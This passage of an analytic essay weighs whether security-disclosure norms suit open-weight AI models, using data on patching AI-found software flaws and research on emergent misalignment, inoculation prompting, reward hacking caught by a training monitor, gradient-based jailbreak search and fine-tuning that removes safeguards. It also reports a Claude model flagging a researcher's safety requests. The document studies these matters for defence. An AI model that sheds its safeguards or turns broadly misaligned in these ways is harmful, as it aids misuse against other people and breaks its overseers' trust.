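| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. This can't be compared directly with the 14% from May, because that figure covers only severe flaws, which maintainers tend to fix first. But after more than five additional months, a large majority of the reported flaws still had no known patch.

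Some of this is normal delay. Suppose maintainers receive 1,000 reports a month for five months and patch every flaw exactly three months after hearing of it. At the end of the five months they will have patched only 2,000 of the 5,000 flaws, or 40%, even though they will eventually fix them all. Anthropic also kept sending reports, and the total it had sent maintainers without outside review rose from 1,129 findings in late May to 3,225 by November. But delay alone could bring the share down to 12% only if most of the reports were very recent or a typical repair took much longer than three months.

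The count also misses some repairs. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic then has to search for the patch using Claude. In the *1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, Garrity counted only 27 patches among 1,611 findings as of 21 July, two months after Anthropic had reported 75 for severe flaws alone. The difference shows how much these figures depend on who is counting and what they can see. Anthropic registers its findings in a public ledger, in encoded form, until it can reveal them. Garrity complained that the ledger had not grown since its launch and that Anthropic had left more than 150 findings unpublished past their disclosure deadline. The ledger had grown to 7,349 entries by November, but outsiders still can't examine most of the findings, and Anthropic, which compiles the totals, sells the models that found the flaws.

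False alarms probably explain little of the low patch rate. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. If the unreviewed reports were equally accurate, only about 190 of the 3,225 would be false, and removing them would raise the share patched from 12% to 13%. The unreviewed reports may be less accurate, and some real flaws will never get a patch because the maintainers consider them harmless or outside what the program is meant to protect against. Even so, the share patched would stay low unless such reports made up a very large part of the total.

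The most likely remaining explanation is that maintainers lack time. They had responded to 71% of the reports, so most reports had reached somebody, though some responses may have been refusals. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. They were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated bug reports from other people. Anthropic wrote in May that severe flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can include only flaws that have been patched.

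There is also a shortage of people to check the findings. More than 31,000 of the possible flaws on the November dashboard had not been through outside review, and Anthropic says that review is the step that limits how many it can report. It also had many confirmed flaws that it hadn't passed on because of limited capacity. On the dashboard, "patched" means that the maintainers have released a fix, which users may not have installed.

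### How often attackers use the flaws that AI finds

A large stock of known, unpatched flaws would be most dangerous if attackers were quickly finding the same ones. So far there is little sign that they are. Garrity combined the vulnerabilities he could trace to Anthropic with a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, for a total of 1,061 that people had found with the help of AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities published in the period. Only one of the 14 came from the Anthropic findings. It was a flaw in the publishing program Ghost that let anyone read a site's database without logging in.

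Garrity concluded that AI was helping defenders more than attackers, and that the warnings around Glasswing had been overblown. The data suggests only that a published flaw is no more likely to be attacked because AI found it. All 1,061 flaws were public, and Anthropic generally waits for a patch or a deadline before publishing, so the rate of attacks on them can't show what would happen if attackers independently found the thousands of flaws that are still secret and unpatched. Garrity also acknowledges that evidence of an attack tends to appear months after a flaw is published.

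The wider trend is ambiguous too. The number of newly published vulnerabilities rose by 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while newly exploited ones rose by only 10%. About 200 came under attack within a month of publication, roughly as many as in earlier periods. Attackers may already have had all the flaws they could use. But the attacks came sooner, with the median time from publication to known exploitation falling from 120 days in 2025 to 80. In 23% of cases, attacks had begun by the day of publication, before most users could have installed a fix.

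### Openness or paid staff

Some organisations fixed AI-discovered flaws much faster than the open-source maintainers did. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with a weaker Claude model. Businesses using Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and proposes repairs, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after its launch. They used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already publicly available.

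Anthropic says the businesses were fast because they were fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers who receive the reports from outside. Closed code might explain the businesses' speed equally well, but not that of Firefox, which is open source and has paid maintainers at Mozilla. Project Zero's results fit the same pattern, since Chrome and Firefox, two open browsers with paid staff, released patches in 30 and 38 days respectively.

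Paid labour is therefore a better explanation than openness, though the comparison has serious limits. Nobody has published how many flaws the businesses found but didn't fix, so their 2,100 patches can't be expressed as a share and compared with the maintainers' 12%. The flaws the businesses found may also have been easier to fix. At Mozilla and the businesses, the people who found the flaws worked for the same organisation as the people who fixed them, so they didn't need to write a report for strangers, wait for a reply or persuade anyone that the problem was real. Volunteers with the same model and plenty of time might have done nearly as well.

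Anthropic could scan more than 1,000 projects for flaws because their code was public, and in principle anyone could have written the missing patches. But the maintainers still had to review and release each patch, and publishing the code did not give them more time to do so. Anthropic has since partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers sort and process the reports.

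AI could also write more of the patches. How much this would help depends on how good they are, and the 2,100 figure doesn't show how many worked. Among more than 4,000 past fixes that human programmers made to open-source software, about 7% failed to fix the flaw completely and nearly 5% damaged the program in some other way. At that 7% rate, about 150 of the businesses' patches would have left a flaw partly open. A company with its own engineers can test for such failures before it installs a patch. A volunteer who receives fifty AI-written patches also has to check each one, and a patch that looks right but isn't may take longer to reject than a bad bug report.

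## Where model weights differ from source code

AI researchers were borrowing ideas from software security long before the July 2026 letter. When OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 in 2019, it called its gradual release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using an older name for coordinated disclosure. Two students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published it. One of them used the same comparison to criticize OpenAI, pointing out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) thought both sides relied on lessons that might not carry over to AI. They set out the conditions under which publishing knowledge helps defenders more than attackers, then asked how well AI research meets them.

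### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers and defenders would each get the knowledge anyway, and whether they could apply it. They also ask how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how easily it spreads. The answers can be compared using two examples. One is a mistake in a web server's code that lets strangers read private files. The other is a way of wording requests that gets a released model to give dangerous advice its developer trained it to withhold.

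Attackers may well discover flaws in either software or a model without help. New software flaws turn up constantly, and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. Anyone with a copy of a model can keep rewording a request until one version works. But very few attackers could have trained the model, so releasing the weights gives most of them something they couldn't have made. Shevlane and Dafoe write that the people who gain most from a publication are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to use what it contains but not to produce it themselves. For weights, that includes everyone who can run a model but can't afford to train one.

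Developers often reply that a similar model is already available, as OpenAI did when it released gpt-oss. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers set this kind of argument aside and ask what they would want the whole field to do. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) adds that the number of months by which open models trail closed ones doesn't show how long withholding a model would delay a particular attacker. Withholding might cause a long delay for someone who depends on a free, anonymous download, but none for someone who can get past a closed model's safeguards.

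Applying the knowledge takes some skill in both examples. An attacker has to turn the server flaw into a working attack, at least until somebody publishes a program that does it automatically. For models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.AI, 2026) describes four groups of people: ordinary users who don't modify weights, skilled developers who can modify them on a single server, professional teams, and organisations with resources close to the original developer's. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result, so ordinary users can download it without needing that skill. Casper and colleagues write that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open language models specifically to disable their safeguards. Hardware is still an obstacle, because the largest models need far more computing power than most people have.

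Publishing the server flaw may prompt engineers at every company that uses the program to work on it, and any of them can write a patch. Researchers also study the flaws of released models extensively. But Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argue in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that this research takes more time and resources than research on software flaws, and that outsiders usually lack the training data and code the developer would use to fix the model. Some defenders also don't need the help of published research. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of Facebook, which employs many AI researchers and may well discover how attackers could misuse AI on its platform before anyone publishes it.

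The server flaw can almost certainly be fixed. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and it removes the flaw completely. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in master-key systems that a computer security researcher published in 2003. The only complete remedy he knew of was to replace the locks with ones that had no master key, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. AI misuse can be even harder to prevent when it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, which worked because people trust a familiar voice. Software that detects AI output might help, but attackers can adapt to it. The team that built Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that once a detector had filtered out the articles it could recognise, the remaining ones were harder to catch.

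A patch for the server also spreads easily. A website's owner can install it once for all visitors, and many downloaded programs update themselves. Replacing master-key locks, by contrast, means visiting every building. Fixing a released model is more like replacing the locks, because each person who has a copy must decide whether to replace that copy.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They left out the scientific and economic benefits of publication, which might still outweigh this harm. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites early polling in which experts increasingly thought AI might favour attackers in cybersecurity, at least in the short term.

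### Four differences between weights and code

**People can run model weights but can't read them the way they read source code.** Heartbleed was a missing check on the length of a message, which a programmer could have noticed by reading the right lines. A model's weights contain no line that states when it should refuse a request. Interpretability research can explain some of what weights do, but researchers find many flaws by testing how the model responds to inputs, and they can do much of that through an interface without having the weights. Weights might be more like a compiled program, the machine-readable form in which companies sell their software. Customers can run it and even alter it, but they don't have the source code.

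**Fixing a model usually means retraining it.** OpenSSL's programmers fixed the Heartbleed bug by adding a missing check to the code. A developer who wants a model to stop giving dangerous advice usually has to train it further on examples of better answers. This changes many weights at once, so the developer has to test whether the bad behaviour has gone and whether anything else has got worse. No one can test every request, so even good results show only that the behaviour has become rarer. Casper and colleagues write that it is hard to remove knowledge a model has learned, and that attempts to change particular beliefs can have unintended effects on others. Seger and colleagues describe fixes for these models as often "neither straightforward nor easily implemented". Developers can use a filter as a stopgap in a closed model, but they can't rely on one in an open model.

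**Developers can't recall released copies or make them update.** A company that is unsure of the risks therefore has a reason to wait, since it can still publish the weights next year. Makers of ordinary software can often send updates to old copies, but a file of weights has no built-in way to receive them. People fine-tune the model, rename it and build it into products, so the developer may not know whom to warn. Concordia AI and Z.AI add that when many products depend on the same few models, one unresolved flaw can cause related failures in all of them. Researchers are developing ways to trace a modified copy back to its original, which could help with warnings but wouldn't make anyone install a fix.

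**Some users want the behaviour that the fix would remove.** A flaw in a web server harms the company that runs it, so the company has a reason to install the patch. Some model flaws are similar, because a business doesn't want its model to invent facts or write insecure code. But a person who wants help with a weapon may have chosen a model because it gives that help, and the victims will be other people. Seger and colleagues point out that such users have an incentive to refuse any safety improvement.

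This last difference can make a widely adopted fix almost useless against misuse. Suppose 1,000 companies run the faulty web server and 950 of them install the patch. An attacker then has 50 possible targets instead of 1,000. Now suppose 1,000 people run the faulty model, ten of them to cause harm, and 950 switch to a repaired version. The ten will be among the 50 who keep the old one, so the repair prevents none of the harm they intend.

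### Who benefits from a discovery

A flaw found in a released model can still lead to improvements, but mostly in other systems. The developer can train its next model differently, and companies with closed models can use the finding too. People outside the AI industry can also strengthen defences that work whichever model an attacker has. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) gives examples such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and keeping offline backups of computer systems, but it found little evidence of how well such measures work against harm from AI.

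A released model may become less dangerous over time, because attackers will lose interest in it once better models are available. That won't help much if the better models are also open and as easy to modify.

The software record supports the argument for early release only in part. It is useful evidence that people with the right skills and a reason to look find flaws in things they can examine. Its evidence about repair is less relevant, because patching rates measure how quickly a released program becomes safer for its users, whereas the argument for early release depends on the next model becoming safer. That requires the next model's developer to use what people found in the earlier model, and those findings to remain true of a stronger system.

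Repairs will also tend to last longer in closed models, because anyone who prefers the old behaviour can try to train it back into an open one. A company that publishes its weights could therefore bear much of the burden of early release, while competitors with closed models get a large share of the safety benefit. This gives developers less reason to publish weights for the sake of the safety lessons, though it doesn't refute the argument, which concerns the safety of later systems in general.

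### Unpatched software and community repairs

Supporters of open weights can fairly reply that this contrast makes software look better than it is. Software users often fail to install patches too, as continuing attacks on old vulnerabilities show. For flaws that users want fixed, software and models therefore differ only in degree.

People who have the weights can also improve a released model without waiting for its developer. A hospital whose model handles a local language badly can fine-tune its own copy, whereas a customer using a closed model may have to ask the company to fix it. Some modified models protect other systems. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, the AI company behind the open-weight model Inkling, gives two examples. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to make gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of models that check whether text complies with a written safety policy. The winning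 team in a competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software vulnerabilities.

Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe by accident. Concordia AI and Z.AI cite research showing that training on common, harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. A company that adapts a model for customer service might therefore weaken its refusals without noticing. Community fine-tuning is a good way to fix flaws that bother the people who run a model, provided they check the result. It does much less to prevent deliberate misuse, because people who want a more harmful model can fine-tune it too.

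### Tamper resistance in 2026

Irreversible release would be less worrying if developers could first build in safeguards that survive later changes to the weights. Researchers call this property tamper resistance, and so far they have made only limited progress towards it.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Other researchers had specially trained five of the models to resist attacks. For every model, at least one kind of tampering defeated the safeguards while leaving most general abilities intact. Hossain and colleagues tried many settings for each attack, as a determined attacker might, and weaker testing may partly explain why earlier results looked better. Casper and colleagues observe that people who propose defences often report success against thousands of examples of hostile training or more. When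 other researchers did the testing, the best defence they knew of lasted only several hundred steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. An attacker might need little time or money to overcome even a defence that lasted thousands of steps.

Most of these defences are meant to suppress something a model has already learned. A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) filtered out text related to biological threats. The resulting models were more than ten times as resistant to learning the material later as models given safeguards after training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

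Filtering has other limits. A model that never learned about a biological threat can still answer questions about it if the user supplies a textbook or scientific paper. Casper and colleagues also think that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for general tendencies, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests. The filtering that researchers tried on gpt-oss was ineffective, perhaps because the results depend so much on how the filtering is done. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) disputes that removing information guarantees resistance to tampering. It found that the advantage of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model could disappear under different test conditions.

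Developers may also want to keep the knowledge for some users. A vaccine laboratory might need a model that understands virology, and a developer that relies on filtering would have to train that model separately. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, instead gave the model a removable module for each sensitive subject. Only the virology module could learn from virology texts. A developer could delete that module before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for approved laboratories. With four modules, a single training run produced a model with 16 possible configurations.

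Deleting a module removed the knowledge about as well as filtering did, and the reduced model was about as hard to retrain. However, the largest model tested had only 5 billion weights, and the researchers measured how well it predicted text but did not test it on practical tasks. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate cleanly. Cybersecurity is a likely example, since finding a flaw takes much the same skill whether the person means to patch it or exploit it.

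Some developers already plan for the loss of safeguards. Thinking Machines, for example, does not count refusals as lasting protection for an open-weight model. Before releasing Inkling, it fine-tuned versions of the model to comply with harmful requests, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss, and found them no more dangerous than open models already available for download. Such tests were still rare when Casper and colleagues reviewed the field, and gpt-oss was the only leading open model they knew of with published results. Until tamper resistance improves, developers need such test results before every release, because they must assume some people will use the model without its safeguards.

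## What researchers have learned from open-weight models

The argument for early release depends on developers using what outsiders learn from published weights. Outsiders have found important flaws in AI models, and developers of later systems have adopted some of the remedies. In the best-documented cases, though, researchers made the discovery through a closed model's interface, or companies were already working on the same idea. Open weights have been more useful for explaining flaws and testing whether remedies last.

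### Which research needs the weights

Researchers can do much of their work on model behavior through an ordinary interface, though it may omit some details. François and colleagues point out that some standard accuracy measures require probability scores, which GPT-4's interface didn't provide.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that closed models are, for now, generally unsuitable for evaluating and comparing models and for interpretability. This is too strict for safety research, because finding out whether a closed product is safe requires testing that product.

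Researchers can study some purposely flawed models without open weights, because some companies let customers fine-tune closed models. They have used OpenAI's service to train GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on deliberately bad data. This works only if the company accepts the data and keeps offering the model. A researcher who wants to know how much hostile retraining a safeguard can withstand has good reason to prefer open weights, since a company may block the attempt.

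To study the inside of a model, a researcher needs its weights or a service that runs experiments on them. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) notes that commercial interfaces hide the intermediate results of a model's calculations and its gradients, which show how a small change at one point would affect the output. With the weights, a researcher can change a few numbers halfway through a calculation and see how the output changes. In one of the paper's examples, raising three values inside a small Llama model made it produce "lie" instead of "truth".

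*Modelpedia* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much this kind of work depends on open models. Its automated system extracted 1,026 findings from papers accepted in 2024 and 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Most were correlations from measuring something and comparing it across models or conditions. A minority rested on other evidence, such as changing something inside a model and recording the effect, and most of those findings came from open models. The catalogue covers AI research in general, and a language model sorted the findings, so it can't show how much safety research needs access to model weights.

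Researchers can't answer some questions with the weights alone. To learn how a model would behave if it hadn't been trained on certain documents, someone has to train another model without them, which takes data, code and a lot of computing power.

### From emergent misalignment to inoculation prompting

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The finding matters to developers because a small amount of bad training data could damage a model's behaviour far beyond the subject of that data.

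Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, a closed model, through OpenAI's interface, so their discovery didn't depend on anyone publishing its weights. They also saw the effect in open models, which let other people investigate it with fewer restrictions.

OpenAI then repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and extended it to eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training the model on wrong answers in any of these fields made it broadly misaligned. Subtle mistakes had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones. OpenAI could also look for the cause inside GPT-4o, because it had the weights.

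Outsiders needed an open model to do the same. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba: the original, a version trained to follow instructions, and a version fine-tuned on insecure code. The comparison was meant to test whether the insecure code had eroded the model's earlier safety training. Open weights made it possible for outsiders to find their own explanation, although OpenAI was already looking for one.

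One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the researcher adds an instruction to the fine-tuning examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrated it with maths problems whose answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. A model fine-tuned on these normally picks up both habits. When the examples began with "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered in English but still often used capitals. Tan and colleagues think this works because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

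Tan and colleagues then added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three sets of training data that cause emergent misalignment. One contained insecure code, another contained examples of cheating on tasks, and the third expressed unpopular tastes in art and music. The instruction greatly reduced the misalignment in each case. They did the first experiments on GPT-4.1, through OpenAI's interface, and repeated them on an open Qwen model with 7 billion weights. They also reproduced the effect on emergent misalignment in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights.

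Anthropic has since used inoculation prompting on much stronger models. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that the company used it in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview describes it as a backup in case bad behaviour during training spreads to other situations. The company also used datasets from published papers on emergent misalignment to test the system that monitors its training. The monitor reliably detected all of them, along with about 90% of a set of reward hacks, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. It missed one of the hacks because an inoculation prompt had described the behaviour as allowed.

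This is the clearest case of a published flaw leading to a remedy in a later, stronger system, and it supports the idea of learning from weaker models. It is weaker evidence for publishing weights, because Betley and colleagues found the flaw in a closed model, and Tan and colleagues developed their remedy mainly on another closed model. Tests on open Qwen models showed that the results weren't limited to OpenAI's products, and other researchers could keep those models and check the results themselves. If no company had published weights, outsiders would probably still have found both the flaw and the remedy, as long as OpenAI had kept offering fine-tuning.

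It is also hard to tell how much safer inoculation prompting made Claude, since Anthropic used it alongside several other protections. Results from experiments elsewhere are mixed. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to cheat under an inoculation prompt behaved about as well on other tests as models that had never learned to cheat. Africa and Holmes cite another 2026 study in which inoculation prompting gave only partial protection.

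Another weakness of the remedy is that the bad behaviour can return in the right context. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could still make it broadly misaligned. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that several common remedies could hide the problem in this way. This finding, too, came from a closed model, GPT-4o, which showed much more misalignment when prompts resembled programming work than when the same questions were asked plainly.

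One attempt to fix that weakness needed open weights, because an ordinary interface doesn't let customers change a model's vocabulary. Africa and Holmes replaced the English instruction with an invented word that users can't type. They added the word to the vocabularies of three open models with between 27 and 32 billion weights, taught each model its meaning, used it during fine-tuning, and deleted it afterwards.

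In the cases that could be compared, models treated with an existing form of inoculation gave misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time when a user typed the English instruction. With the invented word, the rate was at most 8%. The largest drop, from 32% to 0.1%, was in a Qwen model fine-tuned on reckless advice about extreme sports.

The new method failed to prevent flattery and harassment, and Africa and Holmes concluded that it hides bad behaviour instead of deleting it. When they gave an attacker the weights, an automated search could bring back much of the behaviour in one of the three models and some of it in another. The method is therefore better suited to closed models, because their developers control what text reaches the model. It appeared only in November 2026, so it is too early to expect developers to have adopted it.

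### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data

*Deep Ignorance*, a study from outside the leading AI companies, produced a method that developers could use. O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from training data. But they trained several of their own models from scratch rather than downloading someone else's. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

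To decide what to remove from the training data, the researchers had the open model Llama 3.3 70B extract key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. A program then searched the training data for these terms and found at least two of them in about 8% of its documents. The strictest filter discarded all of these documents. A less strict one used a small classifier to keep the harmless ones in the last stage of training.

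On multiple-choice questions about the removed material, the filtered models scored barely better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues then trained them on 300 million tokens of the missing text. The models improved but still scored well below a model trained on unfiltered data. The researchers also tried to go further by adding false information about biology to the training data, but this failed and often raised the models' scores. No defence held up when the attacker both retrained the model and gave it relevant documents.

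The team needed the weights to carry out these attacks, and open models were useful as tools. But the published weights of a finished model wouldn't have been enough for the main experiment, because nobody can remove a document from training that has already happened. The study depended more on public training data, a published model design and donated computing power. It is a good argument for sharing those, but it provides much less evidence about what people would learn from a company releasing weights.

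Companies were also filtering their data before the study appeared. OpenAI said it made gpt-oss safer by reusing the filters it had built for GPT-4o (Fortune, 2025). This safety measure moved from a closed model to a later open one, whereas the argument for early release predicts the reverse. O'Brien and colleagues list other developers that had mentioned filtering, but none had explained exactly what they removed or how they checked the results. In 2025, Anthropic compared six ways of identifying harmful documents and trained models without them. It later described its work on removable knowledge as a continuation of that research.

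Even without *Deep Ignorance*, the leading companies would therefore probably have learned that filtering can work. The study added a detailed public method and an unusually hard test of whether the effect survives retraining. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of its authors, told Fortune that publishing the work "enables more people to do better". This matters most for developers that lack the resources to repeat the research themselves. Other researchers have built on the study or worked in parallel. For instance, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, and finds that the method can tolerate labelling mistakes if the model gets enough training.

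It is harder to show that *Deep Ignorance* changed a later model. An online discussion started by the study's lead author (O'Brien, 2026) covered Moonshot AI's statement that it had filtered the training data of a new Kimi model, reportedly to limit its hacking ability. The results on Moonshot's private tests seemed weak, and nothing in the discussion connected the company's decision to the study.

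O'Brien himself worried that the study had painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering. In 2025, he hadn't thought it very important that a filtered model could still use dangerous documents supplied by a user, because the user could read them without the model's help. By late 2026, he no longer found that reasoning convincing, because AI agents were running his experiments around the clock even though he could have written the code himself. He feared that developers of open models would treat filtering as a complete solution. Another participant replied that they had seen little sign of such developers discussing filtering at all.

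### Attacks and interpretability tools

An older result depended much more directly on open weights. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used the gradients of small open models to search automatically for text that would make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. The text they found often worked on closed models too.

A company could have run such a search on its own model. But outsiders needed weights from somewhere to show that attacks carried over from one developer's models to another's, and small models were enough. Closed developers learned from the result that keeping their weights secret wouldn't stop attackers from getting past their models' refusals. Attackers learned that they could practise on a free model before trying a closed one.

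The search method has since become a standard way to test defences. Africa and Holmes used it for their attack on the models with the invented word. It is much harder to say which safeguards in later commercial models exist because of the 2023 discovery. People were already defeating refusals with handwritten prompts, so companies had reason to respond anyway.

Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, is a collection of sparse autoencoders for the company's open-weight Gemma 2 models. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activity inside a model into many separate features, some of which people can recognise as a topic or a tone. Training these tools is expensive, so publishing them lets researchers with less money start interpretability work straight away.

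François and colleagues give Gemma Scope as an example of how openness could help safety research "in the long term". That expectation is reasonable, but it concerns research and doesn't show that a developer has used the findings to make a later model safer. Google could have used the tools on its own models without publishing anything. The release let outside researchers use them too, and its value depends on what those researchers discover and whether developers act on it.

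### Whether researchers use the largest open models

If researchers can learn most of these lessons from small models, developers have less reason to publish their largest ones. A commenter made this objection in 2025 in reply to Ryan Greenblatt's post on open weights. The commenter said safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's large models, R1 and V3, and were instead using QwQ 32B and an 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1.

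On this view, the decision to publish the best small model is separate from the decision to publish the best model of any size. The world could keep most of the research benefits of openness until models with 8 or 32 billion weights could help with bioterrorism, which would happen later than it would for larger models. Filtering small models would also cost developers less, because customers who need deep knowledge of biology would probably choose a larger model anyway.

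Greenblatt agreed that the benefits were very uncertain. He thought further open releases had a substantial chance of hardly affecting safety and some chance of affecting it a great deal. But he pointed out that researchers did use Llama models with 70 billion weights, and predicted that they would move to somewhat bigger ones. According to another comment in the exchange, models of that size could come close to the frontier.

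Figures from the time supported the objection. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues recorded the largest open model studied in each of 184 interpretability papers. Although much better open models were already available, 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%.

Cost explains part of this gap. Just running a model with 530 billion weights takes about a terabyte of memory on specialised chips, so a laboratory has to split the model across many chips and adapt its experiments to that setup. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built a shared service, the National Deep Inference Fabric, to remove this obstacle. It keeps large open models running and lets researchers submit experiments that inspect or change the models' internal calculations. Europe now has a similar service.

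Some researchers have since moved to much larger models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen models with 235 billion and 397 billion weights, alongside GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and found emergent misalignment in all four. The larger Qwen model has about 12 times as many weights as the 32-billion-weight models common in earlier work. The researchers trained the Qwen models through Tinker, an online fine-tuning service, and adjusted only a small set of added weights, which costs far less than changing the whole model. Casper and colleagues also credit the release of R1 with making possible independent safety research on a nearly state-of-the-art model.

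These examples show that the objection now has exceptions, but they can't show what is typical. Africa and Holmes, whose experiments required several rounds of training on each model, still chose models of around 30 billion weights in late 2026. That makes sense when researchers must repeat an experiment many times, and it suggests that small models will remain useful however many large ones become available.

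Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, found that among scientific papers that used a single family of language models, 44% used an open-weight family in 2026. The growth in open-weight use came from Chinese families such as Qwen and DeepSeek, while use of Llama and Mistral fell. These figures cover research of every kind, not just safety research, and they don't show how large the models were. They are consistent with the safety studies, though, several of which used Qwen. Outside researchers' access to modern open weights now depends largely on decisions made in China.

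Large open models may also be useful as research assistants. O'Brien reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable had begun flagging some of his requests for help with the computing side of safety research because they resembled work on making AI more capable. He couldn't yet judge how much this would slow him down. He thought outside safety researchers could use open models as assistants if access to closed ones became scarce or expensive. Small models would be poor substitutes, so this benefit, unlike most of the findings so far, would depend on releasing models close to the frontier.

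## Whether lessons from weaker models hold for stronger ones

AI developers often train a new generation of model from scratch, so repairs to the old model's weights don't carry over. In ordinary software, a fix tends to last because programmers usually build each new version on the old one. AI developers do keep their training data, training methods and tests, but lessons from the old model can improve the new one only if people change these or how they use them.

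Some lessons are facts about how models behave, which can stop being true once models are larger or trained differently. Others are methods and tools, which can fail on a stronger model or work only after someone adapts them. Others are practices, such as evaluation and incident reporting, which can continue unchanged while becoming less informative, as a test does when models learn to recognise it.

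Correcting the training data is the closest thing AI developers have to a lasting code fix. The interpretability company Goodfire studied Olmo 3, a model from the research institute Ai2, which publishes the model's training data and intermediate versions as well as its weights. One stage of Olmo's training used pairs of better and worse responses. Ai2 (2026) reports that this stage improved the model's general abilities but made it more willing to answer harmful requests presented as fiction or hypothetical questions. Goodfire traced part of the problem to pairs that marked the response encouraging compliance as the better one. If a developer corrects those pairs, every later model trained on the same data benefits.

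Goodfire's method can also predict, before a full training run, which behaviours a dataset will strengthen. It found one that nobody would have thought to test for, a greater willingness to write fan fiction in which characters break wind in a pond and kill the fish. Goodfire needed the individual training examples for this work, not just the weights.

### Findings that repeat across models, and one that mostly didn't

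Emergent misalignment is the best example of a finding that holds for many models. Conclusions drawn only from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters would also have been right for a much larger Qwen model and for OpenAI's models.

A more hopeful result comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI found that rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to be corrected, in realistic situations, improved its behaviour on many unrelated tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to repeat this on open models with less success, using their own training data because OpenAI hadn't published its own. The method did work on gpt-oss-20b, which improved in fields it had not trained on and became harder to corrupt by telling it to play a malicious character.

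On two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Inkling-2-Small, the effect was much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data wasn't good enough to teach these models much, and that newer models had less room to improve. The first explanation would mean that developers can keep the approach but have to produce better data for each generation. The second would be fairly reassuring, because it would mean the newer models already behaved well.

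### Fixes that AI agents found on small models

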